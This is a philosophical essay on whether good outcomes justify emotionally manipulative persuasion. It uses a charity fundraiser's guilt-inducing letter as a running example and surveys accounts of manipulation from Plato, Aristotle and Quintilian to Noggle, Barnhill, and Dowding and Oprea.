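# Do Good Ends Justify Emotionally Manipulative Persuasion?

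## What is the dispute about?

Emotionally manipulative persuasion means trying to win people's agreement by working on their feelings in ways the speaker would not call fair argument. Charities, political campaigns, doctors and parents all use it at times, often for purposes most people would think good. Moral philosophers disagree about whether a good outcome can make it acceptable, as part of a much older argument over ends and means. Manipulation deserves separate treatment because the speaker need not threaten, rob or even lie to anyone.

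Suppose a charity cheaply and effectively treats children who would die of a disease if nobody paid for their medicine. Its fundraiser has written a letter to ten thousand households, and every sentence in it is true. It gives the name of a girl who died in March, the price of the drug that would have saved her, and the fact that an average household spends more than that on takeaway food in a month. The fundraiser chose and ordered these facts to make readers feel that they let the girl die, though she does not believe they did. Most of them had never heard of the disease, and she thinks they deserve to feel slight discomfort at most. She also has a plain version that explains what the charity does, what it costs and why she thinks people should give. She expects the plain version to raise £40,000 and the first letter to raise £60,000.

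The extra £20,000 would buy medicine for children who will otherwise die. The dispute is about whether that settles which letter she should post. The usual complaints against charity appeals do not apply, since she tells no lies, keeps none of the money and works for an organisation that does what it promises. If something is wrong with the letter that raises more, it must be what she does to her readers or some more distant effect.

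### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

The encyclopedia article *Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) begins with two people who try to get money from a woman called Valerie without manipulating her. Cody threatens to kill her unless she hands it over. Rick, a charity worker, points out what he takes to be her moral reasons to help people in need. Cody is using coercion, a threat strong enough that nobody could reasonably expect her to refuse. Rick is using rational persuasion, which means influencing someone by offering reasons the speaker takes to be good ones.

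Manipulation is influence that works by trickery, pressure or playing on weakness, and is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics that could reasonably be called manipulation, including charm, nagging, sulking and the guilt trip. Emotional manipulation works by emotional pressure, or by arousing an emotion that the speaker does not think the facts warrant, either in kind or in strength. Philosophers disagree about exactly where manipulation begins, but the fundraiser's letter is a fairly clear case. She threatens nobody, and any reader can throw the letter away. She gives some good reasons, but the extra £20,000 comes from guilt that she herself considers excessive.

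The plain version may also make a reader sad about the girl, and the fundraiser may hope it does, because sadness is a fitting response to a child's death. Whether a letter is manipulative depends on whether the fundraiser thinks the feeling it produces is fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes hard-liners who think it wrong to spend $100 on new shoes when the old pair is still wearable and the money could save a life. A fundraiser who shared that view might think her readers deserved all the guilt her letter made them feel. Her letter would then not be manipulative by the definition above, even if it had exactly the same words as the manipulative one.

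In ordinary speech, to call something "manipulation" is already to criticize it. If the word simply meant "wrongful influence", calling the letter manipulative would make it wrong by definition, and we would learn nothing about the letter itself. Allen Wood, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, therefore recommends using the word to describe the facts of a situation and arguing separately about whether what happened was wrong. Most philosophers who write on the subject do the same.

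### Consequentialism and deontology

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends, directly or through rules, only on how good the outcomes are. Its simplest form, act consequentialism, says an act is right if it leaves a better balance of good over bad, counting everybody it affects, than anything else the person could have done. An act consequentialist would compare all the effects of posting the letter with all the effects of posting the plain version. Those effects include the children's lives, a bad evening in several thousand households, and people no longer opening charity post, so the £20,000 is a strong point in the letter's favour but only part of the outcome.

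Rule consequentialism judges acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of a river into which most residents throw their garbage. One more bag makes no difference to the water and saves a drive to the dump, so throwing it in looks harmless on its own. But if everybody used the dump, they would all have a clean river, which is worth far more to each of them than the saved trip. Rule consequentialists conclude that each resident should drive to the dump, even while the neighbours keep throwing their garbage in the river. They would ask the fundraiser which rule about charity appeals would do the most good if fundraisers generally accepted it. The answer might count against her letter even if sending it would do more good than harm.

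Deontology is the view that some ways of treating people are wrong for reasons other than their outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), its most familiar forms hold that some choices cannot be justified by their effects, however good. The standard example is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. A deontologist would ask what the fundraiser is doing to her readers by sending the letter, and many would also ask what she intends. She can foresee that the plain version may leave a few tender-hearted people feeling worse than they should, but she doesn't intend it to. In the letter, she uses excess guilt as a means of raising more money, and if readers did not feel it, she would expect to raise no more than the plain version does.

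### Absolutely, pro tanto or prima facie wrong

Someone who calls manipulation wrong may be making one of several claims, which are easy to confuse. The strongest is that manipulation is absolutely wrong, meaning wrong on balance whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this claim with a terrorist, Tonya, who has hidden a bomb in a city, and an FBI interrogator, Irving, who could manipulate her into revealing where it is. If manipulation is absolutely wrong, Irving must not do it, even to save the people who live there. Few philosophers accept this view. Applied to the charity, it implies that the fundraiser must not post the letter, even if she expected it to raise £60 million.

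A more moderate claim is that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other reasons can outweigh it. On this view, Irving may manipulate Tonya because so many lives depend on it. The manipulation still counts against what he does, so if he could find the bomb by some decent method, he ought to use that instead. The fundraiser must likewise weigh the medicine against the wrong to her readers, though less is at stake. If she learns that the plain version would also raise £60,000, she has a moral reason to post it, and the money gives her no reason to prefer the manipulative letter.

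A different claim is that manipulation is prima facie wrong. This means that there is a presumption against it, but in some situations the presumption fails and nothing counts against the act at all. The encyclopedia's examples are drama and trickery in games. A playwright who makes the audience weep has done nothing that needs to be outweighed. To use this defence, the fundraiser would have to show that charity letters are like theatre, in that readers know the letters are meant to stir their feelings and accept this. Todd suggests something similar about wearing cologne on a date, where people generally know about and accept such tactics. If the defence worked, the fundraiser would have no moral reason to prefer a plain letter, even if both versions raised the same amount. The comparison looks shaky, though, because theatregoers choose to buy a ticket, while charity letters arrive unasked.

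Marcia Baron defends a combination, which the encyclopedia's entry treats as perhaps the most plausible view. On this view, the presumption against manipulation sometimes fails, and where it holds, the wrong is only pro tanto. The fundraiser would then have to ask first whether anything counts against the letter and, if so, whether £20,000 of medicine outweighs it. Shlomo Cohen rejects even the presumption. He counts as manipulation much of the everyday managing of other people's feelings that social life depends on, and he argues that manipulation is not even typically bad.

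Authors use these terms differently. Todd calls an act prima facie wrong if it is permissible only with an excuse or a justification. This sense is looser than the one above and can cover acts that are wrong pro tanto. He uses "ultima facie" for a wrong that nothing could excuse or justify.

Many deontologists do not hold the absolute view, as McNaughton and Rawling (2011) point out in *Deontological ethics*. Some hold that a moral constraint always matters but may give way, especially when nothing else will prevent a catastrophe. Rawling, in *Deontology*, describes threshold constraints, which forbid a kind of act only up to a certain point. It is hard to say where that point lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism notes that moderate deontologists often forbid killing one person to save five and allow it to save a million, without specifying where the line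 falls between the two. Anyone who thinks that £20,000 of medicine cannot justify the letter, but that £20 million could, has the same problem. Consequentialists can come close to the pro tanto view, since some already count false belief as bad in itself and could count damage to people's judgement in the same way.

### What "the end justifies the means" can mean

Saying that the end justifies the means, or that it does not, is too vague to settle the dispute. Gentzler (2005), answering a reader's question on AskPhilosophers, a website where academic philosophers respond to the public, asked what else could justify a means if not an end. In her view, the real issue is which end to consider. The reader had asked about a police officer who lies in court to convict a man he knows to be guilty. Jailing a violent criminal is a good end, and taken alone it might seem to justify the lie. But courts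 also exist to protect people from false conviction, and they do that badly if witnesses decide for themselves when to tell the truth. The fundraiser also has more than one end. She wants the money this spring, and she presumably also wants the public to keep reading and believing letters from charities.

In *Does the End Ever Justify the Means?*, the philosopher Mortimer Adler argued that a bad end justifies nothing, while a really good end justifies any means that truly serves it. He added that the means must not defeat the end "in any way", a condition that could make his view much less permissive than it sounds.

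"The means" is just as vague. Critics of consequentialism often use extreme cases. In one from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you keep your grandmother bound and gagged in the cellar and make her sign over her pension, which pays for clean water in distant villages and saves hundreds of lives. A fundraiser who thinks that medicine for dying children justifies causing some undeserved guilt is claiming only that this end justifies this means, which doesn't commit her to defending kidnapping. Gert (2005), also writing on AskPhilosophers, observed that only actions that would otherwise be wrong need a justification, so the fundraiser has nothing to justify if she posts the plain version.

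"End" can also mean either the outcome a person intends or the one that actually comes about. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes in a freak accident and kills him. If rightness depends on actual outcomes, Alice acted wrongly, though nobody should blame her. If it depends on the outcomes she could reasonably foresee, she acted rightly. Similarly, if the charity's warehouse burned down with all the new medicine inside, the children would be no better off, and only someone who judges by reasonable expectation could still say that the end had justified the letter. But good intentions alone don't make an expectation reasonable. A fundraiser who has never checked whether guilt brings in more money has no grounds for expecting that it will.

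The word "justify" is also ambiguous. In *O wielorakim sensie formuły „cel uświęca środki”*, a Polish article on the proverb's many meanings, Karwat notes that the word can mean explain, excuse or authorise, and that the verb in the Polish version literally means "sanctify". If the fundraiser tells a colleague that she had children to treat, she may be explaining herself, asking for forgiveness, or claiming that she was entitled to act as she did.

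### A question from the public

In March 2016 AskPhilosophers published a question from a man who called himself "grandpa". He asked about manipulating public opinion for good purposes, which is the fundraiser's problem on a much larger scale. He thought that such manipulation harms reasoning, treats people as pawns, smacks of elitism and sometimes leads to polarisation or violence. But he also wondered whether he had "held onto youthful idealism for far too long", since perhaps anyone who wants to do good on a large scale has to manipulate people now and then. Doing so might be as defensible as lying to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding, which Kant notoriously claimed would be wrong. He had found no philosophical writing on the problem, and he particularly wanted to hear of philosophers who defend such manipulation on consequentialist grounds. Cholbi (2016) replied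 that such a defence is easy to imagine, but he expected consequentialists to be more hesitant about it than they first appear.

The man worries that a campaign could cause polarisation and violence, and that it could treat people as pawns. These are different kinds of worry, because a campaign that caused neither outcome might still treat people as pawns. His realism depends on the factual claim that nothing else would work, which may be true of some campaigns and false of others.

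His comparison with the murderer is less helpful than it looks. Deceiving the murderer seems fair partly because he, like Tonya, intends to kill someone. Most members of the public have no such intention, and neither do the ten thousand households on the fundraiser's list. Anyone who manipulates them can't use their bad intentions as a justification, so more of the justification has to come from the good result.

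## When does an appeal to emotion become manipulation?

Both of the fundraiser's letters may move their readers, but only one is manipulative. So arousing an emotion isn't enough to make persuasion manipulative, and philosophers disagree about what else is needed.

### Emotions as reasons

Emotions can be fitting responses to facts. Someone who sees a tornado coming has good reason to be afraid, and the fear is useful because it fixes attention on the tornado. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, adopts the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's idea that emotions, when they work properly, pick out what matters most from everything a person could notice.

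Emotions sometimes get in the way of reasoning. *Emotional Arguments* (2010), a conference paper on ancient and modern views of the subject, gives the example of predicting who will win the football World Cup, where loyalty to a team tends to spoil people's judgement. A team's strength doesn't depend on what its supporters hope. Pity for earthquake victims, by contrast, belongs in any decision about how to respond, because their suffering is itself a reason to help them.

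Logicians traditionally counted the appeal to pity as a fallacy. Douglas Walton, who wrote a book on emotion in argument in 1992, thought this too simple. *Who Is Afraid Of Emotion In Argument?* (2006) discusses one of his examples, in which a mother wants her daughter to visit old Aunt Tillie, who has done a lot for the girl. The mother tells her that she ought to have certain feelings, and Walton thought this a perfectly good way to persuade her. In his view, appeals to emotion are typically weak arguments, but they can supply an "added little push" that tips a disputed question one way. They go wrong when they give pity more weight than it deserves. He proposed a scale of five degrees and called only the lowest definitely fallacious, the one at which speakers use emotion to stop people from asking critical questions.

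The 2006 paper explains differently why the mother's appeal works. A feeling by itself is only a fact about the person who has it. It supports a conclusion if the circumstances make the feeling appropriate and the feeling makes the action appropriate. When both conditions hold, nobody actually has to feel anything. A daughter who feels nothing for Aunt Tillie should still visit her, because her aunt can reasonably expect it. The fundraiser's plain version meets both conditions, since a child's preventable death calls for compassion and compassion calls for help, even from a reader who is unmoved. Her other letter depends on guilt that she doesn't think the circumstances call for. If readers didn't feel that guilt, she would have no argument for the extra £20,000.

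Gilbert, in *Emotion, Argumentation and Informal Logic* (2004), goes further than Walton. He argues that emotional arguments can be perfectly rational, and that people should judge them by the standards logicians already use for everyday arguments, which are whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. An expression of emotion is "acceptable" if it is genuine. Carozza (2007), in *Dissent in the Midst of Emotional Territory*, builds on Gilbert's work with an example of two business partners. Lee casually suggests hiring an accountant, and Marco lets it pass. If Lee had become excited about the idea, Marco would have learned how much it mattered to Lee. If Lee had faked the excitement, Marco would have been misled about how much he cared.

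Trudy Govier, whom Gilbert quotes as an opponent, holds that even legitimate emotions are not in themselves good reasons for belief or action. This disagreement matters less for charity letters than it seems, since both could accept that a child's death is a reason to give. Gilbert himself writes in *A Memoir on Emotion* (2026) that far more people now argue with emotion than with logic, which is "not always a good thing", and that we should direct and control our emotions as well as respect them.

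In *Insights for Argumentation Theory from a Cognitive-Motivational Approach to Emotions*, Santibáñez (2026) borrows a distinction from Maria Miceli and Cristiano Castelfranchi between arousing an emotion and appealing to one that the listener would feel later. An appeal such as "You'll regret it if you don't visit your aunt" is an ordinary argument from consequences, in which the consequence is a feeling. The listener can ask whether she would regret it and how much that matters. Arousing an emotion has what Miceli and Castelfranchi call an a-rational element, because the emotion automatically gives the listener a new goal, whatever her other goals are. Santibáñez finds both methods in an episode of *The Simpsons*, in which Lisa tells her brother Bart to look deep inside himself for the spot that feels bad because he hurt her. Bart grumbles that this is stupid, but he finds the spot and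 apologises.

The distinction between arousing an emotion and appealing to an anticipated one doesn't show where manipulation begins. Lisa arouses remorse, but she thinks Bart ought to feel it. A fundraiser who warned readers of sleepless nights she didn't expect them to have would be appealing to an anticipated emotion, but she would be deceiving them.

### Bypassing reason and hiding the influence

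Hardly anything would count as manipulation if manipulation had to bypass reason, as many people think it does. The clearest case would be a subliminal message that made people drink Coke without thinking about it, if such messages worked as well as people imagine. None of the ten everyday tactics listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, including guilt trips, completely cuts out the target's thinking. The fundraiser's readers also think when they read about the girl, compare the price of the drug with what they spend on takeaways, and decide to give.

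On a looser definition, manipulation is any influence that works by something other than reasons. The letter would then count, but so would graphic pictures on cigarette packets, which can frighten smokers without telling them anything new. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, defends such pictures. She suspects that most people who decided against smoking partly because of the pictures would endorse that decision, or at least not repudiate it, and notes that a government agency can hardly debate the pros and cons with every smoker. She also distinguishes influences that bypass reasoning, often unnoticed, from those that work against it, such as induced fear, which people usually notice. The guilt the letter induces belongs in the second group, because readers know that they feel it.

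One could reply that the pictures appeal to reason after all, because fear of lung cancer is a reasonable response to cigarettes. That seems right, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we then need to know which appeals to emotion are reasonable, and that is close to the question we hoped to answer with the idea of bypassing reason.

In Massimo Renzo's more careful version, manipulators exploit people's reasoning instead of bypassing it. They deliberately make people respond badly to the reasons they have, which can include getting them to do the right thing for the wrong reason. This fits the fundraiser's letter well. She believes her readers have good reason to give, but she gets many of them to give because of something else. But reasons can be moral, prudential or of several other kinds, and the encyclopedia's entry notes that such accounts are hard to judge until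 their defenders say which kind they mean.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. Guilt trips don't fit this definition well, because a man whose mother sighs that he never visits usually knows what she is doing. Other philosophers reply that manipulators hide their intentions, even when their methods are obvious. This covers some cases, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither methods nor intentions. The fundraiser hides part of what she intends. Her readers know that the charity wants money and may suspect that the letter was meant to make them feel bad, but they don't know that she thinks they have very little to feel bad about.

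### Trickery

Other philosophers treat manipulation as a kind of trickery. A liar tricks someone into a false belief, and a manipulator may also trick someone into other faulty states of mind. Noggle says that people act manipulatively when they try to make someone fall short of certain ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. Beliefs should be true, and the ones a person attends to should be relevant to the matter at hand. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should be appropriate to the situation and make things stand out only as much as their relevance warrants.

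In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry with her when only sadness or regret would be appropriate. In another, Jack and his partner Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may soon lay people off, because he expects her to give in once she is anxious. Her anxiety may be appropriate, but her job has nothing to do with the decision. The fundraiser's method is closer to Paul's, since she tries to produce strong guilt where she thinks slight discomfort would be appropriate.

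People often disagree about which emotion is appropriate, so Noggle has to say whose standard counts. He chooses the influencer's, by analogy with lying. A liar asserts what he believes to be false, even if it turns out to be true, and a manipulator tries to produce a state of mind that she herself considers faulty. This standard is practical because she can tell when she is breaking a rule against manipulation. It also explains how the same technique can be innocent or manipulative. Noggle imagines someone who vividly describes starving children in Rwanda so that the listener will give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. He doesn't consider this manipulative, even though the speaker relies more on feeling than on argument.

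Blumenthal-Barby has a similar pair of cases. Two doctors show a patient the same vivid video of what might happen without surgery. One thinks the video is the best way to help the patient appreciate the danger. The other thinks the patient is an idiot who couldn't follow the reasons but can be persuaded by fear. She objects to the contemptuous doctor's approach because it damages his relationship with the patient. Noggle would need to know how much fear each doctor thinks the danger warrants to decide whether either is manipulative. If neither wants the patient to be more frightened than that, the contemptuous doctor is at fault for his contempt rather than for manipulation.

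Noggle's standard also means that sincere people never act manipulatively. A racist who stirs up fears that he shares is not manipulating anyone, though Noggle adds that he may be doing something worse. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, on which the state of mind being induced must actually be faulty. If the hard-line fundraiser is wrong about what her readers deserve, her letter is manipulative by Hanna's standard but not by Noggle's. The objective standard may be closer to what her readers care about, but nobody has a settled way to measure how much guilt is appropriate, and honest people could violate the standard without knowing it.

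Noggle's standard makes manipulation hard to detect from outside. Suppose Smith makes Jones very angry. To tell whether Smith acted manipulatively, we would need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have. Noggle concludes that people would do better to examine their own intentions than to blame others for manipulation.

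Claudia Mills (1995), whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, describes manipulation as knowingly offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. The letter fits her description if we count what it implies. The price of the drug is a good reason to think that a reader could afford to help, but the fundraiser himself considers it a bad reason to think that the reader let the girl die. Noggle objects that some manipulators offer no reasons at all, as when they sulk. Anne Barnhill (2014) agrees with him that manipulation makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, but adds that it must do so in ways that are typically against their interests, or probably so in the circumstances. Undeserved guilt is usually against a person's interests, so the letter still counts as manipulation. Giving a nervous job candidate slightly more confidence than the facts warrant might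 not count.

### Pressure and mistakes

Nagging and emotional blackmail don't require trickery. A man who warns a friend that he will sulk unless he gets his way may be telling the truth. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. She is not convinced that she should take it, but she does so to improve her relationship with him. Faden and her colleagues place such cases between rational persuasion and coercion, because the patient could refuse, though she finds it awkward.

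The letter exerts much less pressure than the doctor. Nobody will be upset if a household throws it away, and nobody need know. A reader who refuses is left only with the guilt itself, which a donation would relieve. A collector who stood on the doorstep looking wounded would be a clearer example of pressure. Plenty of manipulation also involves no pressure at all. In Shakespeare's play, Iago drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife, and Othello feels no pressure from him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

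In 1978 Joel Rudinow started from the idea that manipulators use deception or pressure, or play on a supposed weakness. Such definitions cover the familiar cases, including the letter, but they don't explain why we call both Iago's trick with the handkerchief and a long sulk manipulation.

In a 2025 book, Noggle argues that all manipulation works by inducing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure produces akrasia, which means acting against one's own judgement about what is best, as when a parent gives in to nagging for a phone but still thinks it is a bad idea. The letter can cause either mistake. Some readers will come to believe that they let the girl die. Others will see that their guilt is undeserved but send £20 to be rid of it, even though they think the money would be better spent elsewhere. But pressure probably doesn't always work through akrasia. The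 patient who takes the drug to please her doctor may have sensibly judged that his goodwill is worth it.

Real fundraisers may never have asked what their readers deserve to feel. Suppose this one had tried both versions on a few hundred households and posted whichever raised more. She would not have intended to cause undeserved guilt, so by Noggle's 1996 standard she would not have acted manipulatively. Michael Klenk would disagree, because he thinks manipulators are people who don't care whether their method shows the target any reason to do what they want. Marcia Baron also thinks recklessness about the method can be enough, provided the person is trying to get someone to do something. Their view seems better here, because otherwise the fundraiser could avoid manipulating people by caring less about what they deserve to feel.

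Shlomo Cohen (2025) thinks manipulation has no strict definition. In his view, cases of manipulation resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees and are linked by the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the features that make the metaphor apt include getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, having unwanted effects, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. The letter has most of these features. The last is the weakest, since people are used to charity appeals that try to upset them. Cohen could call the letter fairly manipulative without saying where manipulation begins.

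### Two conditions for honest persuasion

The political theorists Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea approach the problem from the other side, by asking what persuasion must be like in order not to be manipulative. They give two conditions:

- **Suitable Reasons:** the reasons that a speaker offers for a claim must be ones that she also regards as reasons for accepting it, even if she has other reasons for not accepting it.
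- **Testimonial Honesty:** the speaker must intend to give relevant and truthful information, and not to hide information pertinent to her intentions.

Persuasion is manipulative if it breaks either condition, and not otherwise. The reasons don't have to be good. A man who recommends a vaccine because none of his vaccinated friends has caught the disease has weak evidence, but if he finds it convincing, he is not manipulating anyone. The speaker also doesn't have to act on the reasons herself. For example, a teetotaller can honestly argue that beer from a small local brewery is a better choice than beer from a large company.

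Someone can meet one condition and break the other. A seller who calls junk food nutritious, knowing that it isn't, breaks Testimonial Honesty, though he may think nutrition would be a suitable reason to buy it. In a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, a man argues against the existence of God to push someone towards suicide. He believes what he says but does not regard it as a reason for anyone to die, so he breaks Suitable Reasons.

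The fundraiser's letter seems to meet Suitable Reasons if we consider only what it states, because she regards the girl's death, the price of the drug and the readers' ability to pay as reasons to give. But Dowding and Oprea use "reason" broadly enough to include feelings and unstated suggestions that move an audience. The extra £20,000 comes from undeserved guilt, which she does not regard as a reason to give, so the letter breaks the condition.

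Testimonial Honesty requires more than true sentences. The fundraiser arranged her true sentences to suggest that readers let the girl die, which she believes is false, and she hides her purpose. If she added a line admitting that she wanted readers to feel guiltier than they should, she would no longer be hiding her intention, but she would still be relying on a reason she considers unsuitable. The plain version meets both conditions without such a line.

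A fundraiser who just posted whichever version raised more money would not meet the two conditions, because Dowding and Oprea treat indifference to whether one's reasons are good as a typical form of manipulation. They also think manipulation comes in degrees, and they judge the degree partly by how embarrassed a speaker would be to disclose her real reasons.

### What depends on the definition

Most of these accounts count the fundraiser's letter as manipulative, but the choice between them affects how hard it is to justify manipulation. Faden, Beauchamp and King's category is so wide that it includes offering students extra credit for attending a lecture. Blumenthal-Barby objects that most people would not call this manipulation. If it is, then some manipulation hardly needs a justification. Cohen's view that manipulation is not typically bad also depends on a wide concept of it. A wide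 concept doesn't help the fundraiser much, because her letter could still be wrong even if offering extra credit is harmless.

A wide definition of manipulation becomes implausible when combined with the view that manipulation is absolutely wrong, because the professor would then have to withdraw his offer.

If "manipulation" means wrongful influence, no good end can justify it, because justified influence would not count as manipulation. Irving, the interrogator looking for the bomb, would either be acting wrongly or not be manipulating his prisoner.

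Wood argues against such definitions because he thinks moral arguments should point to objective facts that give us good reasons to condemn or approve of something, not merely express our feelings about it. He compares these definitions to defining "murder" as wrongful homicide. Nobody can use the word in that sense to prove that a killing was wrong, because they must already know it was wrong before they can call it murder.

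Wood's argument is compatible with a definition that helps explain manipulation's bad reputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers can link manipulation to something like deception, which we have separate reasons to dislike, without making manipulation wrong by definition. Noggle does this when he describes manipulation as leading people astray. If he is right, readers who call the letter manipulative are complaining that the fundraiser tried to make them feel something she believed they should not feel. She can admit this and still argue that the children's medicine justifies it.

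## What is the case for manipulating people towards a good outcome?

Defenders of manipulation usually argue that a good result can justify it. Greek and Roman writers debated this, mostly with courts and governments in mind. Modern consequentialists have turned it into a short formal argument, and political organisers have made rougher versions.

### Plato's medicine

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that some lies are useful. He says everybody hates to be ignorant in their own soul about the most important things, but a spoken falsehood is less serious. A person may tell one to an enemy, or to a friend who has gone mad and is about to do harm, and then it works as "a sort of medicine".

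Socrates concludes that only the city's rulers may lie for the public good, just as only doctors should handle medicines. He then proposes a lie for them to tell, meant to make people care more for the city and for one another. The citizens will hear that they were all formed inside the earth, which makes them brothers, and that God mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and brass and iron into the farmers and craftsmen. Socrates is embarrassed by the story, and his companion Glaucon thinks the first generation would never believe it, though their descendants might.

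Unlike the fundraiser's letter, the story is false, but it is also meant to produce a feeling that the facts don't support. Cholbi suggests that Plato is arguably defending political manipulation on consequentialist grounds, since it creates loyalty to the state, which promotes justice. Schwartz argues in *Falsehood and Lies in Plato's Political Thought* that the story protects the philosophers' claim to rule by making their upbringing look natural. If Schwartz is right, the people who decide that the lie is good for the city also have a personal interest in it.

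The argument depends largely on comparing rulers with doctors. Doctors know more about health than their patients do, and Plato thinks that carefully trained rulers would know as much about the good of a city. Anyone who doubts that such political experts exist has little reason to let rulers lie. The fundraiser has a stronger case than most politicians because she knows that the drug works. But deceiving the mad friend benefits him, whereas her readers lose money and a pleasant evening so that other people's children can get well. She is also a private individual, and Socrates says that private individuals should not use lies as medicine.

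In another dialogue, the *Gorgias*, Plato has Socrates attack rhetoric as a branch of flattery. Socrates says that cooks pretend to know which foods are best for the body but aim only at pleasure, and that if a cook and a doctor had to compete before an audience of boys, the doctor would starve. Rhetoric, he says, is to justice as cookery is to medicine. Socrates is criticizing speakers who aim at what is pleasant and ignore what is best, whereas the rulers in the *Republic* are supposed to know what is best and aim at it. So Plato could consistently condemn the orators of Athens and still allow his rulers to lie.

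### Aristotle's carpenter

In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle makes an objection that applies even to speakers with good aims. The handbooks of his time taught litigants to arouse prejudice, pity and anger in the people judging their case. He compares this to warping a carpenter's rule before using it. He says a litigant only has to show whether something happened, and he approves of the Areopagus, an Athenian court that forbade talk about anything else.

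A verdict is useful because it reflects what the jurors concluded from the facts. If a speaker has stirred up their anger, the verdict may reflect only what the speaker wanted, just as a carpenter who bends his ruler gets a false measurement. The fundraiser's readers use their sense of guilt to judge how much they owe to other people. Her letter makes that sense less accurate, even if they end up giving the right amount.

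Aristotle also thought that truth and justice naturally tend to prevail, so when judges decide wrongly, the speakers on the right side must have argued badly. If so, good causes should seldom need manipulation. He admitted that even a speaker with exact knowledge can't instruct some audiences, but he advised arguing from ideas that everybody already accepts.

In the next chapter, however, Aristotle lists stirring the hearers' emotions as one of three means of persuasion, alongside the speaker's character and the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Aristotle’s Rhetoric* describes how he later ties each emotion to a typical object, such as anger to an apparent insult and pity to apparently undeserved misfortune. This suggests a way to reconcile the two chapters. A speaker who shows that someone's misfortune was undeserved gives the jury grounds for pity without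 warping their judgement. But knowing what arouses each emotion would also help a speaker who wanted to invent an insult.

### Quintilian's reply

Aristotle's comparison of a judge to a straight rule assumes that the judge reasons well before the orator speaks. The Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian thought that many judges don't. In *Institutio Oratoria* (translated by Butler in 1920), he answers critics who said that rhetoric relies on vices because orators tell lies and excite the passions. He replies that neither is disgraceful if the motive is good, and that orators often have to trick unenlightened judges to keep them from making mistakes. He says there would be very little scope for eloquence if all judges were philosophers, but that someone who has been driven off the right road can only get back to it by another detour.

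His argument can be set out in steps:

1. Whether it is disgraceful to mislead or excite a judge depends on the orator's purpose.
2. Leading a judge to a just verdict is a good purpose.
3. This judge will reach an unjust verdict if the orator sticks to honest argument.
4. So the orator may mislead or excite this judge.

The argument relies on three assumptions that Quintilian does not defend here. The orator must know which verdict is just, and know it more reliably than the judge does. He must also be able to tell that honest argument will fail, which is hard to know before trying it. And the judge must have no right to decide on an accurate view of the facts, or at least no right that matters once he is about to decide wrongly.

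Quintilian defines an orator as a good man skilled in speaking, so an orator must have good intentions, but he can still be wrong. Quintilian accepts that just causes might lead two wise men to take opposite sides of a case. Each could then sincerely conclude that he had to trick the judge for the sake of justice, and the verdict would go to whichever man was better at tricking him.

Later in the book, Quintilian gives examples of when a good man might hide the truth from a court. He starts with lies that even the strictest Stoics allowed, such as those we tell sick children for their own good or use to divert an assassin from his victim. In court, he says, an orator may lie for a man who plotted against a tyrant, or for someone whose rightful act the judge would wrongly condemn. The orator may also seek the acquittal of a guilty man who will reform, or of a guilty general whom the state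 needs to win a war. The Roman statesman Fabricius once backed a personal enemy and bad citizen for consul because the man was a capable commander. Asked why, he said he would rather be robbed by a fellow citizen than sold into slavery by the enemy.

An orator who defends the tyrant's enemy leads the judge to a just verdict, but one who gets a guilty general acquitted leads him away from a just verdict to serve the public interest. Someone who accepted the first case because justice matters so much could reasonably reject the second. Quintilian adds that he doesn't expect such cases to come up often.

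Quintilian is not quite a consequentialist, though. He judges deception by the speaker's motive, and a well-meaning orator might still free a man who goes on to kill somebody. He also holds that the art of rhetoric lies in speaking well, whatever the result, just as a pilot is still a pilot when a storm drives him off course. His practical worry about faked feeling is that insincerity always betrays itself, and he says the speaker who best inspires a feeling has felt it first. If that were always true, his kindly deceivers would usually fail.

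The fundraiser has a good motive and knows more about the disease than her readers do. It is less clear whether she meets Quintilian's condition that there be no other way. The plain version would raise most of the money honestly, so she can pay for most of the medicine without manipulating anyone. But she thinks only manipulation would raise the last £20,000, and the children whom that money would save would not be helped by the rest.

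### The modern argument

An act consequentialist can do without Quintilian's appeals to motive and character. The argument has two premises:

1. An act is right if its outcome is better than that of anything else the person could do instead.
2. Manipulating these people would have a better outcome than anything else the speaker could do instead.
3. So it is right to manipulate these people.

Cholbi gives the example of a state that can't fight a just war against a hostile enemy without public support. Someone might argue that its leaders should manipulate the public into supporting the war if the good consequences outweigh the bad.

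The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of the premises. Deontologists and rule consequentialists reject the first. Cautious act consequentialists accept it and usually deny the second, arguing that manipulators get found out and make mistakes. People who think being manipulated is bad in itself can accept both premises, but the second is harder to satisfy if they count the manipulation as part of the outcome.

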